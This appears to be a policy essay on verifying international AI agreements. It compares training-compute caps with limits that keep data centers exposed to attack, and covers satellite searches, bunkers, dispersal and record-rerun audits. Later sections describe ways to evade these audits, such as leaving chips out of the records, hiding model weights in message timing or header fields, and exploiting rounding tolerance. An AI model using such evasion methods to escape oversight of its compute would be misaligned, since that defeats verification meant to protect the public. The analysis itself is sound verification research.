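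Anyone involved in a secret project might also reveal it, and a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents needs builders, electricians, suppliers and skilled engineers. Scher and Thiergart expect protected whistleblowing and interviews with staff to work well, and point to strong precedents for both. Informants tend to become less useful at the same size that satellite pictures do, because a smaller site employs fewer people and leaves fewer traces.

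A search can limit the size of each hidden site but not the number of sites. Scher and Thiergart worry about sites with around 5,000 chips that work together on one training run. Twenty sites of 5,000 H100-equivalents would each draw about 5 megawatts, below the cutoff in Clymer's sample, and together they would match a single site of 100,000. Only bookkeeping could show that so many chips were missing.

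An exposure limit needs the accounts for another reason. Clause A requires nine tenths of a state's chips to be at no more than thirty large sites, and inspectors cannot calculate nine tenths of an unknown total. If a state declares 2 million H100-equivalents and inspectors find 1.8 million at the large sites, the state appears to comply. But if its true total is 2.6 million, the large sites hold only 69 percent of its chips.

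### How much hidden compute each promise can tolerate

No search will find every undeclared site, so the practical question is how much a missed site could do before someone found it. Wasil and colleagues want detection to come before a state gains a meaningful unauthorized advantage. For a training cap, the amount of training a missed site could do is its computing power multiplied by the time it runs undetected.

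> Training compute = number of H100-equivalents × 10^15 operations a second × share of full speed × seconds

A skilled team might run its chips at 40 percent of full speed, slightly above the one third assumed so far. A thousand H100-equivalents would then perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second and reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.

| Total training compute | 1,000 H100-equivalents (1 MW) | 10,000 (10 MW) | 100,000 (100 MW) |
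|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

Suppose inspectors would need a year to find a hidden site. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, they could tolerate missing a site with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, because it would take the whole year to reach the cap. The largest site they could tolerate missing shrinks in proportion to the cap, to about 8,000 H100-equivalents at 10^26 FLOP, 800 at 10^25 and 80 at 10^24.

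These estimates could easily be off by a factor of two. They are based on the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers, but the chip can do almost twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses. At that speed, the times in the table would be about half as long, and the tolerable sites about half as large.

Published proposals fall across this whole range. Of the four with strict ceilings that Koopmanschap and Barten review, one sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The 10^24 proposal also forbids using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. An installation of 100 H100-equivalents, which fits in a shipping container, could reach that amount in 29 days. Even 16 H100s would reach it in about six months, so the proposal's monitoring threshold of 16 H100s is less extreme than it seems.

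Satellites will not find sixteen chips, so an agreement this strict has to rely on the accounts, informants and whatever the parties let inspectors see.

The two proposals with a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP are more forgiving, and they also limit how fast any computing cluster may run. One sets the limit at 10^19 operations a second (10,000 H100-equivalents) and the other at 10^20 (100,000 H100-equivalents). The lower limit is right at the 10-megawatt line, and the higher is at the top of the range in which Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might hide a site. Both proposals also require licenses for much smaller clusters, at 100 and 1,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors could not enforce the licensing rules from a distance, but a state that evaded them with a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would still need decades to exceed the main ceiling.

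An exposure limit doesn't cap compute, so how much hidden compute is too much depends on what the rival fears. If the rival fears a giant project that would leave everyone else behind, the natural comparison is with the largest known sites. A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents has less than 1 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, and one of 100,000 has about 7 percent.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is also seven percent the size of Colossus 2. A hidden site of that size would be small beside Colossus 2 but as large as a major Chinese AI center. If a conflict destroyed the data centers that both sides had left exposed, a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents might be the largest one still running.

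If inspectors track all new chips, a state's hidden stock can't grow, while the declared stock keeps growing. The record for computing capacity at a single site has been doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a hidden site with 7 percent of the largest site's capacity would have about 2 percent a year later. The hidden site would therefore matter less each year under an exposure limit aimed at giant projects, but under a training cap it would keep adding operations toward a fixed ceiling, and better methods would make each operation more useful.

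Premise 1 therefore holds, provided that "significant" undeclared compute can mean as much as tens of thousands of H100-equivalents. Whether Premise 2 holds depends on the cap. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, finding undeclared compute is very likely the hardest part of verification, and the search must be far finer than an exposure limit requires. With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, verifying either promise requires much the same search, which inspectors could probably carry out if the sites were not carefully hidden.

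### Whether a modest hidden site is enough

The distinction between giant and modest projects may be less useful than this suggests because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, better methods lower the compute needed for dangerous abilities. Such methods might, for example, let a developer train one of the world's most capable models with 10^26 FLOP.

A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete that run in 289 days, and one of 100,000 in 29. Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors cannot rule out sites of either size. A state could then train a frontier model without building anything a satellite would be sure to find, which would undermine an exposure limit as well as a cap.

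It would be worse for the cap in one way, because a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, which inspectors could hope to verify, would allow such a model. To stop it, the parties would have to set the ceiling below 10^26 FLOP, and the largest hidden site they could tolerate would shrink to fewer than 8,000 H100-equivalents.

The 10^26 FLOP in this example would cover only the final training run. Developing a model takes much more computing, because researchers first try out ideas on smaller models, discard most of them, test the results and start again. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that Anthropic was using about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 40 percent of full speed, that many H100s would perform 10^26 operations in less than two and a half days.

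Much of that capacity serves customers. OpenAI, the only leading developer to have published its computing capacity over several years, split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research (including training). Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and sees the same pattern at other companies. If Anthropic's split was similar, it would have had about 600,000 H100-equivalents for research and training at the end of 2025. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need sixty years to do what those could do in one year, and a site with 100,000 would need six.

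The AI Futures Project seems to have something like this in mind when it plays down the chips that its inspectors would miss. According to Astral Codex Ten, it calculates that if China hid 1.5 percent of its compute and devoted it to the most dangerous military AI it could make, the hidden effort would still need more than a decade to develop AI that rapidly improved itself and gave China a decisive advantage. Yet 1.5 percent of China's compute at the end of 2025 was 30,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10^26 training run in about three months. The two figures are compatible because a decisive advantage would take a long program of research, of which any one training run is a small part.

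This reassurance has a weakness, because a secret project doesn't have to do its own research. A training cap would normally leave developers free to experiment with models below it. They could work out the best methods at declared sites, under inspection and without breaking any rule, and the state could save its hidden chips for the one run that exceeds the cap. The hidden site would then need only enough compute for that final run. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would have 289 days to find a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents before it exceeded the cap.

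An exposure limit would give inspectors less time than that, because it lets the declared sites train any model. The state could train a model in the open and copy the finished file to the hidden site, where it would immediately be out of the rival's reach. A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents could run far fewer copies of the model than a large data center could, but it would not have to spend any time training it. Inspectors would therefore have to find the site before the model was finished.

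## Checking that a declared site is exposed

Even if inspectors trust a state's list of sites, they still have to confirm that a rival could disable those sites. Defenders of exposure limits can argue that this is much easier than verifying a training cap. Data centers are large, exposed buildings that change slowly, while the calculations a cap restricts leave no mark on the building.

That reply is right about only some parts of exposure. A rival can stop a project most easily if it knows where the site is, nothing shields the building, no weapons defend it, the state running the project has few such sites, and nobody can resume the work elsewhere.

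| Feature | Satellites | A visit |
|---|---|---|
| Known position | Confirm that a data center stands where the state declared it | Confirms that the declared chips are inside |
| No burial or shielding | Usually settle it, if they recorded the construction | Settles it for older buildings, mines and tunnels |
| No active defense | Show fixed launchers and radars | Finds smaller equipment such as jammers, but cannot rule out launchers that arrive later |
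| Concentration in few places | Show the size of each known site | Counts the chips there, but not the national total |
| No means of resuming work elsewhere | Do not settle it | Does not settle it, because a copy of the model could be anywhere |

A site's location is its easiest feature to check. In April 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran published a video with a map of Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt data center under construction in Abu Dhabi. The location was not public, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. A hostile state that can find a large site without help should have little trouble confirming a declared address.

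### Why burial shows

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat. An underground 100-megawatt data center therefore has to get rid of about 100 megawatts of heat, usually through cooling towers or chillers on the surface, or through pipes to a river or the sea. Satellite images might show cooling equipment with no building of matching size beside it. The equipment would also remain open to attack, and the chips could not run for long without it.

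The digging is also conspicuous. If 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit on about 2,000 square meters, a million need about 200,000 square meters. Digging a cavern of that area, ten meters high, means removing 2 million cubic meters of rock, which is more than 130,000 truckloads at 15 cubic meters each. This estimate excludes the space for cooling equipment and for the rock pillars that hold up the roof.

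An ordinary data center takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long, which would be 4.5 to 12.5 years. Their time estimate and their total cost estimate of several hundred billion dollars are both for housing the world's largest supercomputer, and they accept that smaller underground sites are easier to cool.

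Satellite pictures can reveal even ordinary construction early. The Federation of American Scientists used free pictures to follow the Ajman Data Center, a 100-megawatt project in the United Arab Emirates. In May 2024 the pictures showed two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. The developer, Khazna, did not announce the project until October. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but a picture from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August, and the roof was well advanced by November.

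Observers could therefore look down into the building from at least April to August 2025, before the roof covered it. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that pictures of the foundations could show how many rows of racks a hall will hold. A thick layer of reinforced concrete would probably be visible at the same stage. Archived pictures could help with data centers that opened before an agreement, since companies that sell satellite pictures make old ones easier to get than new ones.

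Nothing in the May 2024 picture identified the yards as the start of a data center. The analyst knew where to look because of Khazna's later announcement. Needing such outside information is a serious weakness in a search for secret sites, but it matters little at a declared site, where inspectors already know the location.

Outdoor equipment is also easy to compare with a written limit. The AI company xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but by April 2025 aerial pictures showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite picture from October showed 12. The pictures that revealed the breach were taken from an airplane, which would need permission to fly over a rival's territory. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent for such permission. Under the treaty, states flew unarmed aircraft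 over one another's territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments.

A state can avoid most of the digging by using an existing underground space. The Straits Times reports that companies in the United States, China and Europe have put data centers in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers. In Russia, the internet provider Rostelecom is discussing an underground data center with the mining company Nornickel, according to Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026). A working mine already has tunnels, power lines, ventilation and truck traffic, so adding a data center would change its appearance much less than digging a new cavern would.

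At a declared site, one visit would be enough to tell whether it is exposed, since nobody can pass off a mine as an ordinary building. At an undeclared site, inspectors would need another clue, such as heat. In March 2026, the British company SatVu launched a satellite that can map heat in patches as small as 3.5 meters across. The Federation of American Scientists expects images of that quality to show heat from chillers, roofs and electrical equipment, but leaves testing this to future research.

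### Defenses that can move

The redesign of the Emirati project includes most of the protections an exposure limit would forbid. According to The Straits Times, officials plan to use drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment, and may add blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. They are also considering putting some facilities underground and those with the most sensitive data inside mountains.

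Inspectors could check for some of these measures much more confidently than others. Concrete is hard to move once poured, and a fixed radar is hard to hide because it needs a clear view of the sky. Backup generators are easy to see, but their presence doesn't show that a site is protected against attack, because ordinary data centers have rows of them too. Interceptors on trucks are the hardest to rule out, because a battery could arrive the day after an inspection.

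Defenses built to protect something else can also protect a nearby data center. Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked by Iran during the war. Any interceptors that protect the base from missiles will probably also give the data center some protection. Clause A forbids a state from defending its declared sites, but not from defending a nearby air base. A stricter clause could ban air defenses within, say, 50 kilometers of a data center, but then the state could not defend any city or base in that area from air attack.

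Putting data centers in remote places would make such a rule easier to accept. Hendrycks et al. and Delaney both recommend remote sites, mainly so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war. Satellite images can easily show whether a site is remote. A bare, undefended data center in the middle of a city would pass every test in Clause A, but a rival might hesitate to bomb it.

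### Exposed to which attacker

Whether a site is vulnerable depends on the attacker's weapons. Inspectors can measure a roof or count interceptors, but they can't tell whether an attack would succeed without knowing which weapons would be used. Each rival knows its own weapons, so it could make that judgment privately without revealing them to the inspectors. A treaty that relies on inspectors would have to list physical features they can check, and both sides would have to accept that the list will sometimes be wrong about whether a site is vulnerable.

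Checking compliance with Clause A could give the wrong answer about whether a site is exposed. If the Emirates had signed the clause, their interceptors would violate it. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, so a great power could presumably still destroy the site. An unprotected data center deep inside a large country would comply even if the rival had no weapon able to reach it. Whether either site is exposed could also change as weapons improve, even if the buildings and the treaty stayed the same.

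Recent wars have shown that unprotected data centers are vulnerable to fairly simple weapons. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones disabled three data centers owned by Yandex, Russia's largest search company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. That March, Iranian drones had struck two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. The drones damaged the buildings and cut off power, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage. An inspector could not have predicted all of this by measuring the walls beforehand, but anyone could have reported that the sites had no special protection.

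These attacks have also given governments reasons for hardening that have nothing to do with advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state racing toward superintelligence hardened its projects and refused to negotiate, it would give rivals "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But a state may be hardening its sites against a different threat. Russia's digital ministry has recommended putting especially important strategic data centers underground or in bunkers because of Ukrainian drones, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026). By one Russian university's estimate, Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China in AI. The Emirates are reacting to Iran. A bunker built against drones looks much like one built to protect a bid for dominance, and it also protects the chips from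 rivals trying to stop such a bid.

A treaty could ban bunkers regardless of why a state built them, but states with hostile neighbors would then ask for exceptions, perhaps for walls that stop a small drone but not a heavy missile. Inspectors would have to judge how strong a wall was, which is much harder than seeing whether there is one.

### Vulnerability to hacking

Hendrycks and colleagues would prefer that states disable a project by hacking it rather than bombing it, because some cyberattacks leave few signs and cause little diplomatic damage. An exposure limit that covered only bunkers and air defenses would therefore not address defenses against hacking, the kind of attack they most want to keep possible.

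Satellites can verify that a site has no bunker, but no inspector could verify a promise to stay open to hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state needs only a previously unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, to spy on AI projects at most companies. Suppose American inspectors wanted to confirm that a Chinese laboratory still had such a flaw. They would have to name the flaw to ask about it, and the laboratory could then fix it the same day without changing anything a satellite could see.

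Testing the flaw without warning would not help for long. American hackers might get in, learn that the laboratory was vulnerable that day, and lose their access a week later through a routine software update, even if the laboratory never knew about the flaw. Companies often improve their computer security for ordinary reasons, such as keeping out thieves, whereas they would only build a bunker deliberately.

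Delaney suggests that people who want MAIM to work adopt a coarser form of restraint and avoid "cybersecurity level 5", the top level of a scale for protecting AI models, meant to withstand even the most capable states. Inspectors might recognize a few measures typical of that level, such as a network with no outside connection. They would find it much harder to tell whether a laboratory at a lower level had quietly improved its security. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja described security at most AI laboratories as "remarkably lax", and a laboratory could tighten it without any excavation.

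Hacking may still deter a rival without any verification. Delaney points out that China could hide malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim that it had. American officials might then hesitate to use the model for military work because they could not be sure it was clean. The threat depends on this uncertainty and would end if an inspection found the code.

Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention "joint off-switches" as one way to make MAIM more stable. A shared switch that stops the chips would be easier to inspect than a secret flaw, because both sides could know how it worked and test it together. But inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody had bypassed it or moved chips beyond its control. That would require lasting access to the computers, so the exposure limit would lose much of its advantage over a training cap.

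### What survives the loss of a site

Six months after the Iranian strikes, Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in one of its three groups of data centers in the Emirates, and its Bahrain operation was effectively offline. But most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

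Yandex's losses may last longer because the struck data centers held its three supercomputers, which run on American A100 chips that Russia cannot easily replace. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the attack to set back Russian AI. The effect of losing a site therefore depends on whether the owner has enough chips elsewhere, which an inspector who examined only the struck building would miss.

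An AI training run can survive an attack if a copy of the model is stored at another site, as an Amazon customer's data can. Developers save copies of a model as they train it so that they don't lose weeks of work when a chip breaks. Suppose a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents needs 29 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and a missile destroys it on day 20. If the developer has sent a recent copy to another site of the same size, that site can finish the run in about nine days. The attack would destroy a lot of expensive hardware without delaying the model much.

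These copies are too small for inspectors to find. A finished model with a trillion numbers, stored in two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A half-trained model takes up several times as much space because the developer also has to save working data from training, but the drives holding it would still fit in a suitcase. A treaty could ban backups, but inspectors could not realistically search every drive in a country.

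But they could count the places where work might resume. Clause A allows up to thirty large sites, and a rival that wanted to stop a project for good would have to disable every site with enough chips to take over the work, or at least threaten to. It would have to act before the developer could move the work again. An exposure limit meant to guarantee that a rival could do this would have to restrict the state's spare computing as well as the protection of each site.

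### One campus or a hundred small sites

A 1-gigawatt campus holds about a million H100-equivalents. If a state divides the same chips among 100 sites of 10 megawatts, the attacker has 100 targets instead of one. Each site holds about 10,000 H100-equivalents and is at the edge of what satellites can reliably identify.

An attacker may also lose a convenient way to disable many chips at once if the chips are spread across many sites. At Colossus, which had an expected capacity of about 300 megawatts, the Federation of American Scientists counted three electrical substations. An attacker might stop most of the chips there by destroying those three, without hitting the main building. A hundred scattered sites would draw power from many different parts of the grid.

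If the state has no other AI chips, this arrangement breaks Clause A, which requires nine tenths of a state's AI chips to be at no more than thirty large sites. But a state with 10 million H100-equivalents could legally put 9 million at thirty large sites and spread the other million among the hundred small ones. It wouldn't have to declare any of the small sites, since none holds more than 10,000. Developers are getting better at splitting one training run among distant sites. If these hundred could work together without losing speed, they would reach 10^27 FLOP in 29 days.

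The negotiators could close this gap by requiring the state to declare every site with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents. But the rule would cover buildings that inspectors cannot tell from supermarkets in satellite images. Inspectors would have to rely on records of where the chips went, the same records they would need to verify a training cap.

Dispersal also avoids much of the expense of burial. The state needs more buildings and grid connections, but it can use ordinary warehouses and cooling equipment. Satellites are therefore best at detecting burial, the form of protection that a state has the least reason to choose. Delaney lists both hardened underground sites and distributed training as ways for the United States to continue its AI work under attack. An agreement that banned only bunkers might mainly encourage distributed training.

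Innocent growth can produce the same pattern. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* describes the AI boom as both creating enormous campuses, which will become valuable targets, and spreading data centers to new regions. Companies often build near their customers or wherever they can get electricity. The Emirates first planned a single 5-gigawatt campus of about 26 square kilometers but will now probably spread much of it across the country, according to four sources in a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If nobody had reported the reason, an analyst looking at the new sites would struggle to tell whether their owner feared Iran, lacked power at the original site or wanted to escape an American attack.

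With a numerical limit such as Clause A's thirty sites, inspectors don't have to guess at motives. But a company could break the agreement by opening an ordinary data center near its customers.

### Where exposure is easier to verify than a cap

The Federation of American Scientists warns that satellite pictures are poorly suited to tracking what a data center does after it opens, because so little changes outside. That is a problem for verifying a training cap, since a site looks the same during a forbidden run. But the lack of visible change helps in verifying an exposure limit, because if a site looks the same as last year, its owner has probably not buried it or surrounded it with fixed defenses.

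Position, burial and fixed defenses are therefore easier to check than compliance with a cap, and inspectors could do much of the checking without entering the country. Mobile defenses can appear between two inspections, as a training run can, but they are outdoors while they operate. Concentration is no easier to check than a cap, because inspectors need the same count of the state's chips for either agreement.

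The remaining parts are probably harder to verify than a cap. To check a cap, inspectors can concentrate on places with enough chips to exceed it, whereas a copy of a model could be on any drive in the country. Vulnerability to hacking is even harder to verify, because inspectors would have to confirm that a weakness exists without the site's owner learning what it is.

An exposure limit that inspectors could verify would thus be a modest promise not to bury declared data centers or put fixed defenses around them. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that rumors of a fortified site might provoke an attack, and the promise could still calm those rumors. But it would not assure a rival that destroying the declared data centers would stop the project.

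## Checking that a declared site keeps to a limit on training or capability

According to premise 3, checking how a state uses its chips takes little extra work once the state has declared them and let inspectors in. Whether that is true depends on the limit. States could agree to anything from a complete shutdown to a ban on models with particular abilities, and inspectors would need very different evidence for each.

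| Limit | What inspectors must establish at declared sites | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| All chips switched off | The chips draw almost no power | Meters, seals and cameras |
| A ceiling on chips per site | No large group of chips can work together | Counting chips and restricting their links |
| A cap on each training run | No model has received more than the permitted computation | Workload verification |
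| A cap on later training | No finished model has received more than a small further amount | Workload verification in finer detail |
| Restrictions on research | Nobody is developing forbidden methods | Checks on staff, code and experiments |
| A limit on capability | No model has the forbidden abilities | Tests of the models |

The table lists the limits roughly from easiest to hardest to check, but the order of the last two is debatable because they are hard in very different ways.

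### Limits on the hardware alone

A complete shutdown is the strictest limit and probably the easiest to check. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws about 100 megawatts when its chips are running and very little when they are off. Inspectors could put meters between the chips and every source of power, including the backup generators. The meters wouldn't have to be very accurate, because if operators secretly kept 1 percent of the chips running, those 1,000 H100-equivalents would need about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

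A shutdown may therefore be about as easy to check as the absence of a bunker. Satellites could help with both, since chips produce no heat when they are switched off. But operators could restart a site within days, so the instruments would have to stay there between visits.

A limit on the number of chips per site lets some work continue. Counting the chips is easy, but several small groups of chips could still train one model together over a network. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest slowing the connections between groups. This would hinder training more than answering customers, because chips constantly send each other corrections to the model's numbers during training but only need to send text to customers. Each group might have 128 chips, with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else.

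Training a model generates far more traffic than serving it to customers. For a model with a trillion numbers, producing one token (a word or piece of a word) takes roughly two operations per number, so 128 H100s at a third of full speed could write at most about 21,000 tokens a second. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) puts the packaging around each token sent to a customer at about 200 bytes, so the chips would send at most a little over 4 megabytes a second. One full set of corrections for the same model, at two bytes per number, is 2 terabytes. Sending it over a link limited to that rate would take more than five days, and an ordinary training run exchanges corrections many thousands of times. Working alone, the 128 chips would need about sixty years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

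Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could impose such a limit with minor changes to existing equipment and without seeing any code. However, developers might learn to train with smaller and less frequent exchanges, so Scher (2026) suggests in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that an agreement might also ban research on decentralized training. Another possibility is to build chips that can run models but cannot train them. According to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work, the specialized chips now on sale would probably train models inefficiently, if at all, but a determined state might use them anyway.

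Premise 3 is close to the truth for a shutdown or a cap on how many chips can be linked. It is harder to defend when the agreement lets large groups of chips train models up to some limit, because permitted and forbidden runs use the same equipment in the same way.

### Workload verification step by step

Inspectors might try to recognize forbidden training from outside, by its pattern of power use and network traffic. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if a state disguises its work, although it would be easier if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could learn the pattern each kind of work produces.

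The main alternative is to check the operator's own records. The idea goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), and later proposals use the same basic procedure.

1. The operator declares what each group of chips did, for example that it trained a certain model for six hours with certain code and data.
2. The operator calculates a hash of each record and gives it to the auditor. A hash is a short string of digits computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can realistically construct a different file with the same one. The operator keeps the files but can no longer alter them unnoticed.
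3. After receiving the hashes, the auditor picks some segments of the work at random.
4. The operator sends the files for those segments to a data center that both sides trust, which repeats the work. For a segment of training, it starts from the copy of the model saved at the beginning and applies the declared code and data.
5. The trusted data center compares its result with the one the operator recorded. If they don't match, the record was false.

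The auditor can then add up the computation that each model received and compare it with the cap.

Suppose the chatbot site trains a forbidden model in June and records the work as ordinary conversations. If the auditor picks an hour from June, the operator must produce questions and answers that would have kept the chips busy for that hour. It could invent the questions, but the chatbot would have to generate matching answers, and chips doing that are not training. If the operator submits fewer conversations and exaggerates how long they took, the rerun will show that the work needed much less computing than the operator recorded.

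The auditor doesn't have to account for every calculation. In Scher and Thiergart's description, the final step is to show that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation. The chatbot site has 72 million chip-hours in June. If the auditor can account for 70 million, the other 2 million could have supplied about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP at a third of full speed. That is well below a cap of 10^26 FLOP but enough to violate a cap of 10^24.

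### How many segments to check

Rerunning every segment would take a second data center as large as the first, but rerunning a random sample is enough to make cheating risky. If a share f of the segments is false, the chance that k random checks find no false segment is (1 − f)^k.

> Chance of catching at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1 percent of the segments are false, 300 random checks catch at least one with 95 percent probability. Cankaya and colleagues give a stricter example, in which only one record in a thousand is false and 3,200 checks detect false records with 96 percent probability. These probabilities don't depend on the size of the data center. If each segment covers 100 chip-hours, 300 checks take 30,000 chip-hours, which a trusted facility with 100 comparable chips could finish in less than two weeks.

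The number of checks needed depends strongly on the limit. At a third of full speed, the chatbot site performs about 10^27 FLOP a year. A forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP would account for about a tenth of the year's records, so around 30 checks would give 95 percent confidence of detecting it. But one published proposal also forbids adding more than 10^23 FLOP to an existing model. The site could do that much in 50 minutes, or about one ten-thousandth of a year, so catching it would take roughly 30,000 checks.

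Later training is also harder to recognize. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. While the model makes these attempts, the chips do the same kind of work as when they answer customers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, class the attempts as internal use of a model, alongside tests and coding assistants, with a separate category for customers' conversations that the company later trains on. An auditor cannot tell from one hour's record whether the work was part of training, because that depends on what the company did with the resulting text afterward.

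The formula also assumes that the operator cannot predict which segments the auditor will choose, and that the auditor can tell true records from false ones by rerunning those segments. The second condition is difficult to meet with AI chips. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding, so rerunning an honestly recorded segment may give slightly different results. The auditor has to tolerate small differences, and Cankaya and colleagues warn that an operator could exploit that tolerance.

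By far the most important assumption is that the records cover all the work done. If the operator leaves 20,000 of its 100,000 chips out of the records and describes the other 80,000 truthfully, f is zero, and the auditor would find nothing wrong however many checks it made.

### Making sure the records are complete

Cankaya and colleagues try to solve this problem with a device on the data center's connections to the outside world. It would hash everything that enters or leaves and send the hashes to the auditor. A developer could still train a forbidden model inside, but would struggle to get it out unnoticed, because any outgoing traffic would have to match some declared work. Using the model to answer customers would also be risky, since a rerun with the declared model would give different answers.

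An operator might smuggle the model out in small pieces, hidden in the timing of messages or in their spare header fields. The device would therefore even out the timing and overwrite those fields with random numbers that neither side could choose alone. It would also work without a chip that both sides trust. Passive optical splitters would copy the light in the cables, so the operator could confirm that only the expected hashes reached the auditor.

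The design could work at sites with 100,000 chips or more, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. But it depends on guards and cameras to stop data from leaving by other routes. A half-trained model fits on drives in a suitcase, so someone would have to search luggage. Other systems would have to find undeclared compute, rerun the recorded work, and check whether that work was allowed.

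*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, so an operator who deceived one might still be caught by another. Some layers rely on the AI chips themselves or on separate equipment around them, and others rely on people, such as whistleblowers. The methods include sensors that use physical signals to estimate how much computing took place, and ways to check work that has nothing to do with AI, such as the weather center's forecasts.

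### How much of this works today

No one has yet shown that workload verification works at the scale of a frontier data center. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before anyone could use them. They were more hopeful about a secure processor attached to each AI chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the declared work. They thought engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

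Harack, Trager and colleagues gave the clearest timetable in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025). They judged that states could not yet verify rules on data center computations but could do so after five years of serious effort. Their scheme needs special hardware in the data centers and a separate data center that both sides have verified. The estimate rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across distant sites with little loss and that AI methods improve quickly.

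If the serious effort had begun at once, the five years would end in mid-2030. On July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on such tools, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The request suggests that they thought the effort was still much too small.

Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, was by then developing a pilot system to record and rerun the work of a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing was testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team at Lucid tries to defeat the methods and publishes the results, including failures. These are sensible first steps, but a rack holds only dozens of chips, compared with hundreds of thousands at a frontier site.

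Premise 3 is therefore false today for a training cap. Inspectors can look for bunkers with existing methods, while verifying workloads needs equipment that exists only as designs and pilots. Much of the extra work only has to be done once, though. If engineers develop reliable recorders and the two sides build a trusted data center, adding another declared site should take fairly little extra work or money, and premise 3 could become roughly true in the 2030s.

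### Checking research and capability

Even perfect workload verification would not be enough to enforce restrictions on research, because important experiments can use very little compute. Scher cites Barnett's study of the new methods used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half took less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. The chatbot site performs that much computation in 30 seconds, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of about 8 H100-equivalents in the world.

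Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might help, most of which concern people and organizations. Eight are meant to uncover or prevent secret projects, for example through informants, search warrants and sting operations. Twelve apply to organizations that have declared themselves, five to the use of declared chips, and three to the spread of dangerous models and methods.

Governments already use several of these mechanisms in other fields. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and auditors could work inside AI companies in the same way. Another mechanism would have an AI system read all of a company's code and report only whether the code breaks the rules. Inspectors would have to make sure that the system was given the right code every time and that nobody could fool it.

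Scher says that some of the 28 mechanisms are not ready and that others may be undesirable. Banning frontier research might reduce it more than detection would. Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on this research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. A government that secretly sponsored the research could reverse much of that effect.

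Companies could also restrict research by limiting the share of their chips it uses. In an example by Dean and Larsen, capabilities research (work that makes models more capable) drops from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent. The company logs every job, sorts them into categories and publishes the totals, which an outside auditor checks. Dean and Larsen say the basic version of this scheme is too easy to cheat, but further measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to evade the limit.

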